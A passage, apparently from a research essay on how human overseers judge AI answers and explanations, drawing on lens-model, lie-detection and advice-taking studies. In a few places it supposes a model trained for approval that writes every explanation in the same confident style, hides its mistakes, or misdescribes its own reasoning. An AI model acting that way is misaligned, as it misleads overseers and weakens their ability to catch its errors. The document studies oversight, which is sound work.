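An example with invented numbers shows how the equation applies to AI explanations. Suppose the recorded cues are all surface cues, such as confident wording, length and tidy formatting, and that R_e = 0.6, R_s = 0.8, G = 0.9 and C = 0.3. The cue term is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432, and the residual term is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144. Achievement is their sum, 0.576, and three quarters of it comes from the surface cues. If half the answers are right and the overseer accepts half of all answers, about 79% of the verdicts are correct.

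Suppose the surface cues lose all their validity, perhaps because a developer has trained the model for approval and it has learned to write every explanation in the same confident style. R_e then falls to zero, and so does the cue term.

| | R_e | R_s | Cue term | Residual term | Achievement | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues valid | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.432 | 0.144 | 0.576 | 79% |
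| Cues invalid, overseer still uses them | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 59% |
| Cues invalid, overseer ignores them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 65% |

If C stays at 0.3, achievement drops to 0.18. The residual term grows a little because the cues no longer explain any of the difference between right and wrong answers, which is now all residual. But the overseer's verdicts still depend mostly on cues that have become noise. An overseer who noticed the change and stopped using them would reach 0.30. In practice, C might change too. A suspicious overseer might raise it by checking more steps, while a model that had learned to hide its mistakes would lower it.

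The phrase "runs through the surface cues" describes a statistical relationship and may not describe what the overseer does. Imagine an overseer who ignores surface cues such as tone and length, checks every step and is always right. The verdicts then match the truth, so the cues predict both equally well. R_s is therefore 0.6, and G and C are both 1. The cue term is 0.36 and the residual term is 0.64. More than a third of this overseer's achievement falls under the cue term only because the cues correlate with the truth. If the cues stopped predicting the truth, this overseer would still be right every time.

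R_s helps to distinguish the two cases. If verdicts depended only on whether the answer was right, plus random error, R_s would equal r_a × R_e, which is about 0.35 for the first overseer. The actual value is 0.8, so that overseer must be responding to the cues themselves or to something else correlated with them. That other factor could be how plausible the argument sounds, which would be harder to classify as a surface cue.

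### What a positive C can mean

C includes everything useful that the researcher did not record, so we can't treat it as the part of achievement that comes from following the reasons. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gives two ordinary ways C can differ from zero: the analysis has left out a cue, or people use the recorded cues in a non-linear way.

An overseer might notice that explanations of right answers tend to define their symbols. If the researcher recorded only tone and length, the benefit of using this cue would appear in C, even though the cue has as little to do with the argument as tone does. C could also be positive because a recorded cue, such as length, has a non-linear effect. If medium-length explanations are usually right and very short or very long ones are usually wrong, a straight line through the data may show no link between length and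 being right. An overseer who prefers medium length would then agree with the truth more often than the regressions predict.

Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, add that people may respond to combinations of cues or have associations that others don't share. Overseers also have their own knowledge of the subject, so someone who recognises the right answer to a physics problem and skips the explanation will have a positive C without having followed any of the explanation's reasons.

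Whether the reasons fall under the cue term also depends on what the researcher records. If a physicist marked every faulty step and entered "contains a faulty step" as a cue, an overseer who looked for such steps would score mainly on the cue term. The equation separates recorded from unrecorded information, which matches the division between surface cues and reasons only if the researcher recorded every surface cue and nothing else. To find out whether overseers follow reasons, researchers still have to change the reasoning while keeping the cues constant, as Trouche and colleagues did with the Linda puzzle.

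### When both verdict and truth are yes or no

Hammond's psychologists estimated IQ on a scale, but an overseer accepts or rejects an answer that is either right or wrong. We can still calculate r_a by coding both the verdicts and the answers as ones and zeros. In the earlier worked example, where three overseers judged 75 right and 25 wrong answers, r_a is 0.17 for the unaided overseer, 0.13 for X and 0.29 for Y. X gave 12.5 more correct verdicts than the unaided overseer but has a lower r_a, because X mostly became more willing to accept answers. An overseer who accepts everything has an undefined r_a, because a correlation requires some variation in the verdicts. Deferring to the AI more often therefore doesn't automatically raise achievement. But unlike d′, r_a can change with the overseer's criterion and with the share of answers that are right.

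Linear regression is a poor fit for such data, partly because it can predict probabilities below 0% or above 100%. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting an S-shaped curve. But unlike in linear regression, the predictions of one logistic model can correlate with the residuals of the other, so the equation needs three residual terms instead of one.

Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013) used this version in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*. They asked 97 nurses and student nurses to judge whether patients were at risk of sudden deterioration, using vital signs from real hospital records. With written cases, average achievement was 0.55. Multiplying the average values gives a cue term of about 0.47, so the recorded vital signs accounted for most of that achievement. The largest residual term, about 0.04, came from the link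 between the predictable part of the nurses' judgements and outcomes that the vital signs did not predict.

The study also shows how much data the method needs. Each nurse judged 25 cases, five of them repeats. For at least half the nurses, the fitted model reproduced the verdicts almost perfectly, leaving almost no errors from which to calculate the two residual terms that depend on them. Yang and colleagues considered the number of cases too small and had to drop one of the five vital signs. They cite a rule of thumb of five to ten cases per cue for linear models, which need fewer cases. By that standard, a study of all 57 features that Gor and colleagues measured in their trivia tournaments would need 285 to 570 verdicts from each player.

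The choice of method can also change which cue appears most important. Hamm and Yang (2016), in *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria*, compared four versions of the analysis on the same data. The logistic version explained the largest share of achievement, but for up to a quarter of participants, the cue identified as most important depended on the version used.

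### How well people use cues

Researchers have fitted the equation to many kinds of judgement, including sales forecasts and medical diagnoses. Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), combined results for 249 tasks from 86 papers. Achievement averaged 0.56, predictability 0.80, consistency 0.81 and matching 0.80. The product of the last three is 0.52, so the recorded cues accounted for nearly all of the average achievement.

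This is weaker evidence that people judge by cues than it first appears, because most of these tasks gave them nothing else to judge by. A typical participant saw two or three numbers, predicted another and repeated this dozens of times, with no argument to follow. Many of the papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero for those. In their 2007 version, which covered 259 tasks from 78 papers, C averaged 0.05 overall, but 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.17 in tasks with expert judges. Overseers who read a page of reasoning have to find their own cues, so an average from tasks with ready-made cues probably understates how much these overseers use information that nobody has recorded.

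In the 2007 version, matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more, and an explanation offers far more than three. Experts applied their own weighting more consistently than novices, after allowing for differences between the tasks, but did not match the environment any better. People also matched the environment about as well in unpredictable tasks as in predictable ones. So when overseers do badly, the cues may be weak, and the overseers may be using them about as well as anyone could.

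In the same data, a formula that applied a judge's own weights in exactly the same way every time would have an achievement of G × R_e. This averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. On average, the judges lost more by being inconsistent than they gained from whatever they knew beyond the recorded cues. In the illustration with surface cues, the overseer reaches 0.576 and the formula would reach only 0.54, because C is much larger there than in most of these studies.

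Results also vary widely around the averages. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, collected 31 studies in which people received no feedback, as is usual outside the laboratory. In one, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. Their achievement, the correlation between their judgements and how long the patients lived, was −0.001. In another, psychology students forecast sales with an achievement of 0.98. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the estimates and reduced the differences between studies.

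Scholten and colleagues object that the equation describes what people conclude, not how they get there. It assumes that a person gives each cue the same weight in every case, whereas Brunswik thought that people substitute one cue for another depending on what is available. The weights also change with experience. Scholten and colleagues cite evidence that people new to a task first use the most noticeable cues, which may not be the most valid. An overseer who is new to a model might do the same.

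Brunswik also thought experiments should sample situations as they occur, with the usual correlations between cues, an approach he called representative design. Experiments that can separate cues from reasons conflict with this approach, because they create combinations that overseers rarely meet, such as a sound explanation rewritten in a hesitant tone. Researchers probably need both, using natural samples to measure how well overseers do with the explanations they actually see and altered ones to test what would happen if those explanations changed.

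### Wrong cues or weak cues

Lie detection is closer to oversight than most lens-model tasks, because the person being judged may be trying to seem convincing. People are bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges, who classified 54% of statements correctly when guessing would have given 50%. The judges also tended to believe the statements, correctly classifying 61% of the true ones but only 47% of the lies.

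People may be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong things. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 of them was that they avoid eye contact, which has almost no connection with lying. Or liars and honest people may behave so alike that there is little to find. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because teaching people better cues helps only if better cues exist.

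Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used the lens model to decide between them. They collected studies that recorded how speakers behaved and how deceptive others judged them to be, and compared the results with an earlier meta-analysis of how liars actually behave. The table gives some of their correlations. A negative number means that more of the cue goes with honesty.

| Cue | Correlation with seeming deceptive | Correlation with lying |
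|---|---|---|
| Apparent competence | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Plausibility | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Uncertain voice | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Amount of detail | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Logical structure | −0.34 | −0.16 |
| Eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

People said they looked for shifty eyes, but eye contact was less strongly correlated with their judgements than most other cues were. Across 57 cues, the more strongly a cue correlated with lying, the more strongly it tended to correlate with seeming deceptive (r = 0.59). In 25 samples where researchers had measured both in the same speakers, the correlation was 0.72. People mostly erred by giving too much weight to cues that they interpreted in the right direction. The average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with their judgements but only 0.09 with actual lying. Apparent competence is a striking exception, which is worrying for oversight because language models usually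 sound competent. However, the estimate of its correlation with lying comes from only 90 speakers.

Hartwig and Bond then put average values into the equation and obtained 0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93. The 0.36 is how well behaviour predicts lying, the 0.63 is how well it predicts people's judgements, and the 0.93 is matching. They conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and fail mainly because the cues are weak.

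The value of 0.93 is uncertain because no study had measured matching directly. Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the other two numbers, which came from different sets of studies, and by assuming that C was zero. They acknowledge that if C were as large as in other lens-model research, matching would be between 0.73 and 0.86. Using their medians of 0.46 and 0.61 instead of the weighted averages would give about 0.75. If C were 0.29, people could have reached 0.21 with no matching at all, entirely through behaviour that nobody had recorded, but the correlations across cues make this unlikely.

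The conclusion about weak cues does not depend on the exact figure. Even with perfect matching and consistency, achievement using these cues would reach only 0.36. Perfect matching alone would raise it from 0.21 to 0.23. This may explain why training people to spot liars has had little or no effect.

Hartwig and Bond recommend making liars and honest people behave more differently. In one experiment they describe, some participants stole a wallet from a briefcase while others only touched the briefcase. When interviewers began by saying that they had found the person's fingerprints on the briefcase, thieves and innocent people gave equally plausible explanations. When interviewers withheld this and asked whether the person had seen or touched a briefcase, many thieves denied it, contradicting the evidence. The interviewers had created a valid cue by changing the order of their questions.

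For AI explanations, it also matters whether overseers use the wrong cues or have only weak ones. The trivia players in Gor and colleagues' tournaments seem to have used the wrong cues, and training could help with that. If the explanations of right and wrong answers barely differ in any way that overseers can see, training overseers will achieve little, and the explanations or the questions have to change.

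### Telling people how an aid uses its cues

In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, people learned to match and apply cue weights better when researchers told them how the cues related to the target. Telling them whether each judgement had been right, or how they themselves had weighted the cues, made no reliable difference. An overseer who only finds out afterwards which answers were wrong may therefore be slow to learn which features of an explanation to trust.

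Seong and Bisantz (2008), in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*, applied a similar idea to people working with an automated adviser. Participants had to identify aircraft with the help of a decision aid, which combined various measurements into an estimate and varied in quality. Some participants also received information about the aid, derived from a lens model of its judgements.

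Participants performed better and trusted the aid more when the aid was better. Those who received the information about the aid performed significantly better than those who did not, and their trust matched the aid's real quality more closely. They could also compensate for a poor aid. This is experimental evidence that people judge better with an imperfect adviser when they understand how it works, even without an argument for each answer.

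It is less clear which part of the information helped. According to a related chapter, *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012), such information can cover both how an adviser weights cues and how well it performs. Someone who learns that an aid gives too much weight to an unreliable measurement can correct for this when that measurement looks odd, while someone who learns only that the aid is often wrong can only trust it less overall. Either lesson should help a person do better with a poor aid, but only the first teaches them to tell its good estimates from its bad ones.

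The information also came from the researchers, who had analysed the aid and had no reason to mislead anyone. A language model that explains its own answer may misdescribe how it reached that answer, so an overseer has to treat the explanation as one more cue, much as people treat an adviser's confidence.

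## The view that overseers read cues: how people take advice

Psychologists usually study advice with an experiment called the judge-advisor system. A participant makes a first estimate, receives someone else's estimate as advice, and then makes a final estimate. An overseer is in a similar position when they work out a tentative answer before reading the model's, though many overseers see the model's answer first.

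### How far people move

The usual measure is the weight of advice, which Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, write as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a participant guesses from a photograph that someone weighs 150 pounds. The adviser says 170, and the participant settles on 164. The participant has moved 14 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the advice gets a weight of 0.7. The weight would be 0 if the participant had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it.

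People tend to give advice less weight than their own estimates, but this varies. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) examined a Norwegian television game show in which contestants could ask for estimates from family, celebrities or viewers in their home town. Contestants gave the advice an average weight of 0.58, and its source made no detectable difference. Those who had won more of the earlier rounds gave it less weight.

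An average weight doesn't show whether people distinguish good advice from bad. If an adviser is right half the time, a participant who adopts all the right advice and ignores all the wrong advice has an average weight of 0.5. So does a participant who moves halfway toward the advice every time, and so does one who adopts only the wrong advice. The average measures willingness to follow advice, so it is closer to the criterion than to sensitivity. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the weight separately for right and wrong advice, but they need to know which advice is right.

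### Why confidence usually works

Participants in these experiments often know little about their adviser except how confident the adviser seems. The confidence heuristic is the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. This assumption is sensible when confidence and accuracy are correlated.

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) tested how well the rule can work without discussion. Thirty-eight people separately judged which of two displays contained an odd item and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired their responses and, for each question, took the more confident member's answer, after adjusting for differences in people's general confidence. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Someone who hadn't seen the displays could therefore have done better, on average,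 than either member by looking only at confidence.

The rule of taking the more confident answer fails on questions that most people get wrong. In another study, Koriat asked people which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger, and included many misleading comparisons. On the ordinary comparisons, the more confident answer was right 85.9% of the time, against 82.5% for the better member of each pair of people. On the misleading ones, the more confident answer was right only 19.9% of the time, against 26.6% for the better member and 31.9% for the less confident answer.

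Koriat's explanation is that people sample clues from a largely shared pool and feel confident when the sampled clues agree. Suppose 70% of the clues on some question favour the wrong answer, and each person considers five at random and chooses the answer that most of them favour. About 84% of people will then choose wrongly. All five clues will agree for 20% of those who are wrong, but for only 1.5% of those who are right. Confidence therefore rises with an answer's popularity, and popular answers are usually correct. In Koriat's example, the more confident of two people is probably right about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

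In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015), students in 40 pairs compared lines individually, then agreed on answers with their partners. Discussion made them more accurate on ordinary items but less accurate on misleading ones. When they agreed on a wrong answer to a misleading item, their average confidence rose from 72% to 80%. A second experiment with geography questions produced the same pattern.

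In the logic puzzles that Trouche and colleagues used, arguments mattered more than confidence. But a student who is right about two lines cannot prove it and can only point out features such as the number of segments. The more confident member prevailed in only about 58% of disagreements about the lines, so confidence was not the only influence. The students may have exchanged persuasive but misleading reasons drawn from the same clues. An overseer who shares a misconception with a model could be misled in this way even if the model reports its confidence honestly.

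### Confidence without accuracy

Advisers can also exaggerate their confidence. In three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities were reasonably accurate, while the other's were too extreme. A Wake Forest University press release about what appear to be the same experiments, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that the advisers judged 24 stocks and were right about the same number, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

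In Price and Stone's third experiment, the overconfident adviser's manner also affected how many correct calls the students thought that adviser had made. So people may misremember a record they have seen, which would make the effect of confidence harder to correct than if they relied on it only when they lacked information. An overseer who believes a model "is usually right when it sounds sure" may have formed that impression partly from the model's tone.

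Not everyone responds to confidence this way. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, although the difference seems to disappear when the situation suggests that certainty is possible. Advisers could also seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if this lowered their average confidence. Price and Stone, however, found signs that students who enjoy demanding thought had a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser.

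### What happens when people find out

Confidence can make people less credible once others see them make a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested this in two experiments with invented court testimony, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. They found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one, but less credible if the witness had been wrong about when a thief left the victim's room. In the second, 103 people compared a confident and an uncertain witness to a car accident and at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the uncertain one more credible.

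MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people treat confidence as a valid cue until they can compare it with the witness's accuracy. They then favour witnesses who are confident only when they have reason to be. On this view, people rely on confidence provisionally, so overseers should stop relying on a model's confidence once they notice that it has made a confident mistake.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied how easily people could tell whether an adviser was accurate. In their first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and the others 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight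 each time. As in the witness experiments, confidence made accurate advisers more credible and inaccurate ones less credible, but it had no significant effect on how far people followed the advice.

The weight of advice over those five photographs was 0.85 for accurate advisers and 0.50 for inaccurate ones. People distinguished between the two, but still moved halfway towards an adviser who kept being wrong. Leong and Zaki (2017), in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, similarly found that participants who watched advisers predict a stock's performance bet on the predictions more than the advisers' records justified, despite repeated feedback.

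In the second study by Sah and colleagues, 377 people guessed weights from five photographs. Some learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never did, and some could pay to find out.

| Feedback on the adviser | Weight given to confident advisers | Weight given to unconfident advisers | Weight given to accurate advisers | Weight given to inaccurate advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
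| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| At a price | 0.77 | 0.54 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

When people had free feedback, an adviser's accuracy affected how much they followed the advice, but the adviser's confidence had no significant effect. Without free feedback, people followed inaccurate advisers as much as accurate ones, and confident advisers much more than unconfident ones. Oversight of hard questions is more like the second case, because the overseer often never learns whether the answer was right.

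When feedback cost one lottery ticket per photograph, 53% of people with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. A confident tone made people less likely to check the advice, as well as more likely to agree with it. Not checking may have been reasonable, since a photograph could earn at most two tickets. But it is a problem for oversight if overseers check a model less when it sounds confident, because they would then miss more of its confident errors. Among people who bought feedback, the adviser's confidence had no effect on how much weight they gave the advice (0.67 and 0.68). Among the rest, the weights were 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for unconfident ones. People chose whether to buy feedback, so this comparison does not show that feedback removed the effect.

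Advisers may respond to all this by becoming more confident. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) let people sell advice in an experimental market. The sellers were overconfident, and their overconfidence helped them sell. Competition between sellers increased their overconfidence. A *New Scientist* report, quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*, describes what appears to be the first of these experiments. In each of eight rounds, people guessing weights from photographs bought advice from one of four advisers. They could see how confident each adviser was, but not the adviser's estimate. The more confident advisers sold more, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only take or leave a single adviser. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been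 wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

### Reasons with nothing in them

An honest adviser's confidence gives people some information, but an experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) suggests that people sometimes also respond to reasons that contain none. An experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. With five pages to copy, the experimenter got agreement from 60% of people after giving no reason, 94% after claiming to be in a rush, and 93% after saying "because I have to make copies". The last reason added no information, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies.

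With twenty pages, however, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. People apparently considered the content once agreeing was more inconvenient. In a partial replication, Valerie Folkes (1985) found that the kind of reason mattered even for small requests, which is hard to explain if people respond only to the form of an explanation. Letting someone use a photocopier is also a favour, which people can grant without accepting any claim as true.

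Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to software. Thirty people used a prototype app that recommended meals with no explanation, a real explanation or an empty one. Those who saw empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who saw real ones. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured reported trust in the app, not whether people accepted bad recommendations.

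If an empty explanation makes overseers more willing to accept an answer, it should do so equally for right and wrong answers, since it contains nothing that could separate them. That would be a pure change in criterion, like overseer X's. A test would compare how often overseers accept right and wrong answers with no explanation, an empty one and a real one. The hotel-review experiment that Berger and colleagues reanalysed included a suitable empty explanation, in which people saw the AI's verdict beside a review with words highlighted at random.

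### Advising people or combining their answers

People's beliefs about AI also affect how they use advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave crowdworkers identical advice, described as 80% accurate and labelled as coming from either an AI or other people. When the task was to date paintings, which most participants thought an AI would do better, the advice raised accuracy by 11.8 points under the AI label and 7.1 under the human one. When the task was to spot sarcasm, 80% of participants expected people to do better, and participants were more likely to change their answers under the human label. Those who did change their answers moved about as far under either label, so the label acted as a cue that mainly affected whether people used the advice at all.

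Berger and colleagues (2026) set out a model that separates people's willingness to follow AI advice from their ability to tell when it is right. It applies to questions with two possible answers. Let p_H be the chance that a person answers correctly alone and p_AI the chance that the AI does. The model assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. When the AI disagrees, they switch to right advice at a rate H and to wrong advice at a rate FA. An advised person's accuracy is then

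p_H·p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)(1 − FA) + (1 − p_H)p_AI·H.

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the person is right and resists wrong advice, and the third covers cases where the person is wrong and takes correct advice. The formulas for getting d′ and c from H and FA are the same as before, but H and FA now describe only the cases where the person and the AI disagree.

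The alternative is to keep the judgements independent. The person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Berger and colleagues call this a hybrid confirmation tree. If the second person is as accurate as the first and all errors are independent, its accuracy is

p_H·p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)p_H + (1 − p_H)p_AI·p_H.

The two formulas are the same except that p_H replaces H and 1 − FA. So the choice between the methods depends on whether people are better at answering the question themselves or at judging advice about it.

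The independent method did better in all ten datasets, which covered over 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, faked videos, misleading headlines and other subjects. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points, and the pooled gain was about 4.5 points. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The reported rates imply roughly the following results for every 100 cases.

| | AI right, person wrong (21 cases) | AI wrong, person right (13 cases) | Correct in total |
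|---|---|---|---|
| Advised person decides | 7.1 correct (34%) | 10.4 correct (80%) | 17.5 |
| Independent second person decides | 14.9 correct (71%) | 6.1 correct (47%) | 21.0 |

The advised people's rates give a d′ of about 0.43, meaning they had some ability to recognise good advice, and a c of about 0.63, meaning they were reluctant to take any. They under-relied on the AI, even though it was right 77% of the time.

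The independent method is more accurate overall but catches fewer of the AI's errors. Compared with advising people, it raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was usually right. On these figures, advising people would be the better method if accepting a wrong answer were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is often the case in safety work.

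The method also needs people who can answer the question. On the hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than chance, the formula puts the independent method's accuracy at only about 70%, well below the AI's own. The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues compared it with advice that came with an explanation, in 16 conditions. The independent method did better in 11, about as well in two, and worse in three, all from the hotel reviews. Explanations did not change d′ or c in any consistent direction.

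When people consult several AI advisers, they can also take agreement among them as a cue. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 348 people predicted things like a stranger's income with advice from one, three or five AI systems, each right 70% of the time. Three advisers helped more than one, but five helped no more than three. Strong agreement among the advisers led to over-reliance, and a single dissenter reduced it. Agreement is good evidence when advisers make independent errors, but these advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases and so probably shared some mistakes.

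### Advice in place of "I don't know"

Overseers can sometimes decline to judge, which is a useful safeguard when they can't assess an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how AI advice affects that willingness. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

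In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult the model. In a replication with prerecorded answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect held even when people didn't ask for help. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

In the third of the paper's numbered studies, participants weren't paid for accuracy. Those without AI answered "I don't know" 32% of the time and were right 28% of the time. With AI, those figures fell to 2% and 11%. If both are shares of all six questions, wrong answers rose from 40% to 87%. Most of that increase came from people who would otherwise have said "I don't know", but some must have come from people who would have been right had they not accepted the model's wrong answer.

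Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% sure. When reminded of the payments before every question, people declined more often (41% of the time without AI and 8% with it). The payments also made people consult the model less often and raised accuracy among those with access to it from 11% to 16%. Even so, the rates imply that people with AI lost about 36 cents on average, compared with 3 cents without it.

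They were not ignoring the incentive. In an earlier experiment with the same payments, people with AI access reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, high enough to make answering worthwhile by their own estimate. Those without AI reported 37.7. The advice had mainly changed how much people thought they knew. The model was told to answer briefly, so short answers were enough to have this effect.

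These participants followed advice much more readily than those in the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, likely for two reasons. They had little knowledge of their own to weigh against it, and they had not committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas many people in the reanalysed studies had.

Participants may have had good reason to follow the advice, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. Participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to defeat the model, and nobody told them when it was wrong. Someone who had found AI systems usually right about film trivia had grounds to trust this one, and three stronger models the researchers checked were often right on all but the hardest question. The experiments also contained almost no right advice, so they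 cannot measure sensitivity. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

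## Does the route matter? Two views on what to ask of an explanation

Overseers can become more accurate by following reasons, by reading cues, or by deferring more often to a system that is usually right. Some researchers think the route doesn't matter as long as decisions improve. Others think an explanation is useful only if it lets the overseer check the answer. They disagree most about cues, which can improve decisions without letting the overseer check the answer.

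### Explanations as information

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats an explanation as a signal, like a medical test result, and values it by how much it improves a decision. The researcher specifies the possible facts (here, whether an answer is right), the actions open to the overseer, the payoff for each combination, and how often each signal occurs with each fact. The benchmark is an ideal agent who knows these frequencies and always chooses the action with the best expected payoff.

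They define three quantities. The theoretic value is what the ideal agent gains from seeing the details of each case instead of knowing only the overall frequencies. It limits how well anyone could do with an explanation's help. The human-complementary value is the part of this gain still available once the ideal agent has seen the decisions people make without the explanation. The behavioural value is the explanation's actual effect on people, ideally measured by giving it to a random subset.

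The 100 answers from the first worked example, 75 right and 25 wrong, show how these differ. Suppose accepting a right answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses 3 points, and rejecting an answer earns nothing.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Unaided overseer | 45 | 10 | 15 |
| Overseer X | 67.5 | 20 | 7.5 |
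| Overseer Y | 60 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| Ideal agent | 75 | 0 | 75 |

Rejecting everything also scores 0, so 0 is the best score anyone can get without looking at the cases. If the ideal agent can work out from each question which answers are right, the theoretic value is 75. An ideal agent who saw only the unaided overseer's verdicts could do no better than follow them and score 15, which leaves a human-complementary value of 60. The behavioural value is −7.5 for X's explanations and +7.5 for Y's. When wrong acceptances are penalised more heavily, X's explanations did harm and Y's helped, even though X and Y gave the same number of correct verdicts.

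Y may have achieved this by accepting every confidently worded answer and rejecting the rest. An ideal agent could then gain 22.5 points from the wording alone, and Y would have gained all of them. If only better decisions matter, Y has nothing to correct.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal agent who already sees the whole case gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from the case and the AI's answer. An ideal physicist, for example, could derive a page of working from the question alone. Explanations help people because people can't work out everything that follows from what they see. The proof does not cover debates about a story that only the debaters have read, since their quotations give the judge new facts.

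Applied to the hotel-review experiment, the method shows that highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so the real highlights may have been little better than the random ones. People did little better than chance on this task, so they could gain a lot just by agreeing with the AI more, and the behavioural value includes that gain like any other.

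The other two quantities can show in advance whether an explanation has a chance of helping. In a second experiment, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, Guo and colleagues found that most of the explanations contained almost no information that people's own judgements lacked. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. A pilot without explanations would have shown that most of them had little to add.

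Comparing the quantities can also show that a decision-maker is missing something. In a simulated audit, a language model stood in for a human auditor and judged whether a developer had trained another model on toxic comments, using a list of features found inside that model. Three features carried nearly all the available information, but they raised the auditor's accuracy by only 2 points.

### Trusting a thermometer

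People rely on thermometers without knowing how they work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* recounts that in 1973 the philosopher David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Under reliabilist theories of knowledge, someone can know something without being able to say why it is true, as long as the belief comes from a reliable source.

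The same goes for experts. Few patients could follow the reasoning behind a diagnosis, and if they had to follow it before accepting the diagnosis, they would reject advice they have excellent grounds to accept. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma extend the argument to medical AI. They think doctors can justifiably believe a reliable algorithm's results even though nobody can see how it reached them. They add that even with a justified belief about a patient, doctors need to deliberate further to decide on treatment.

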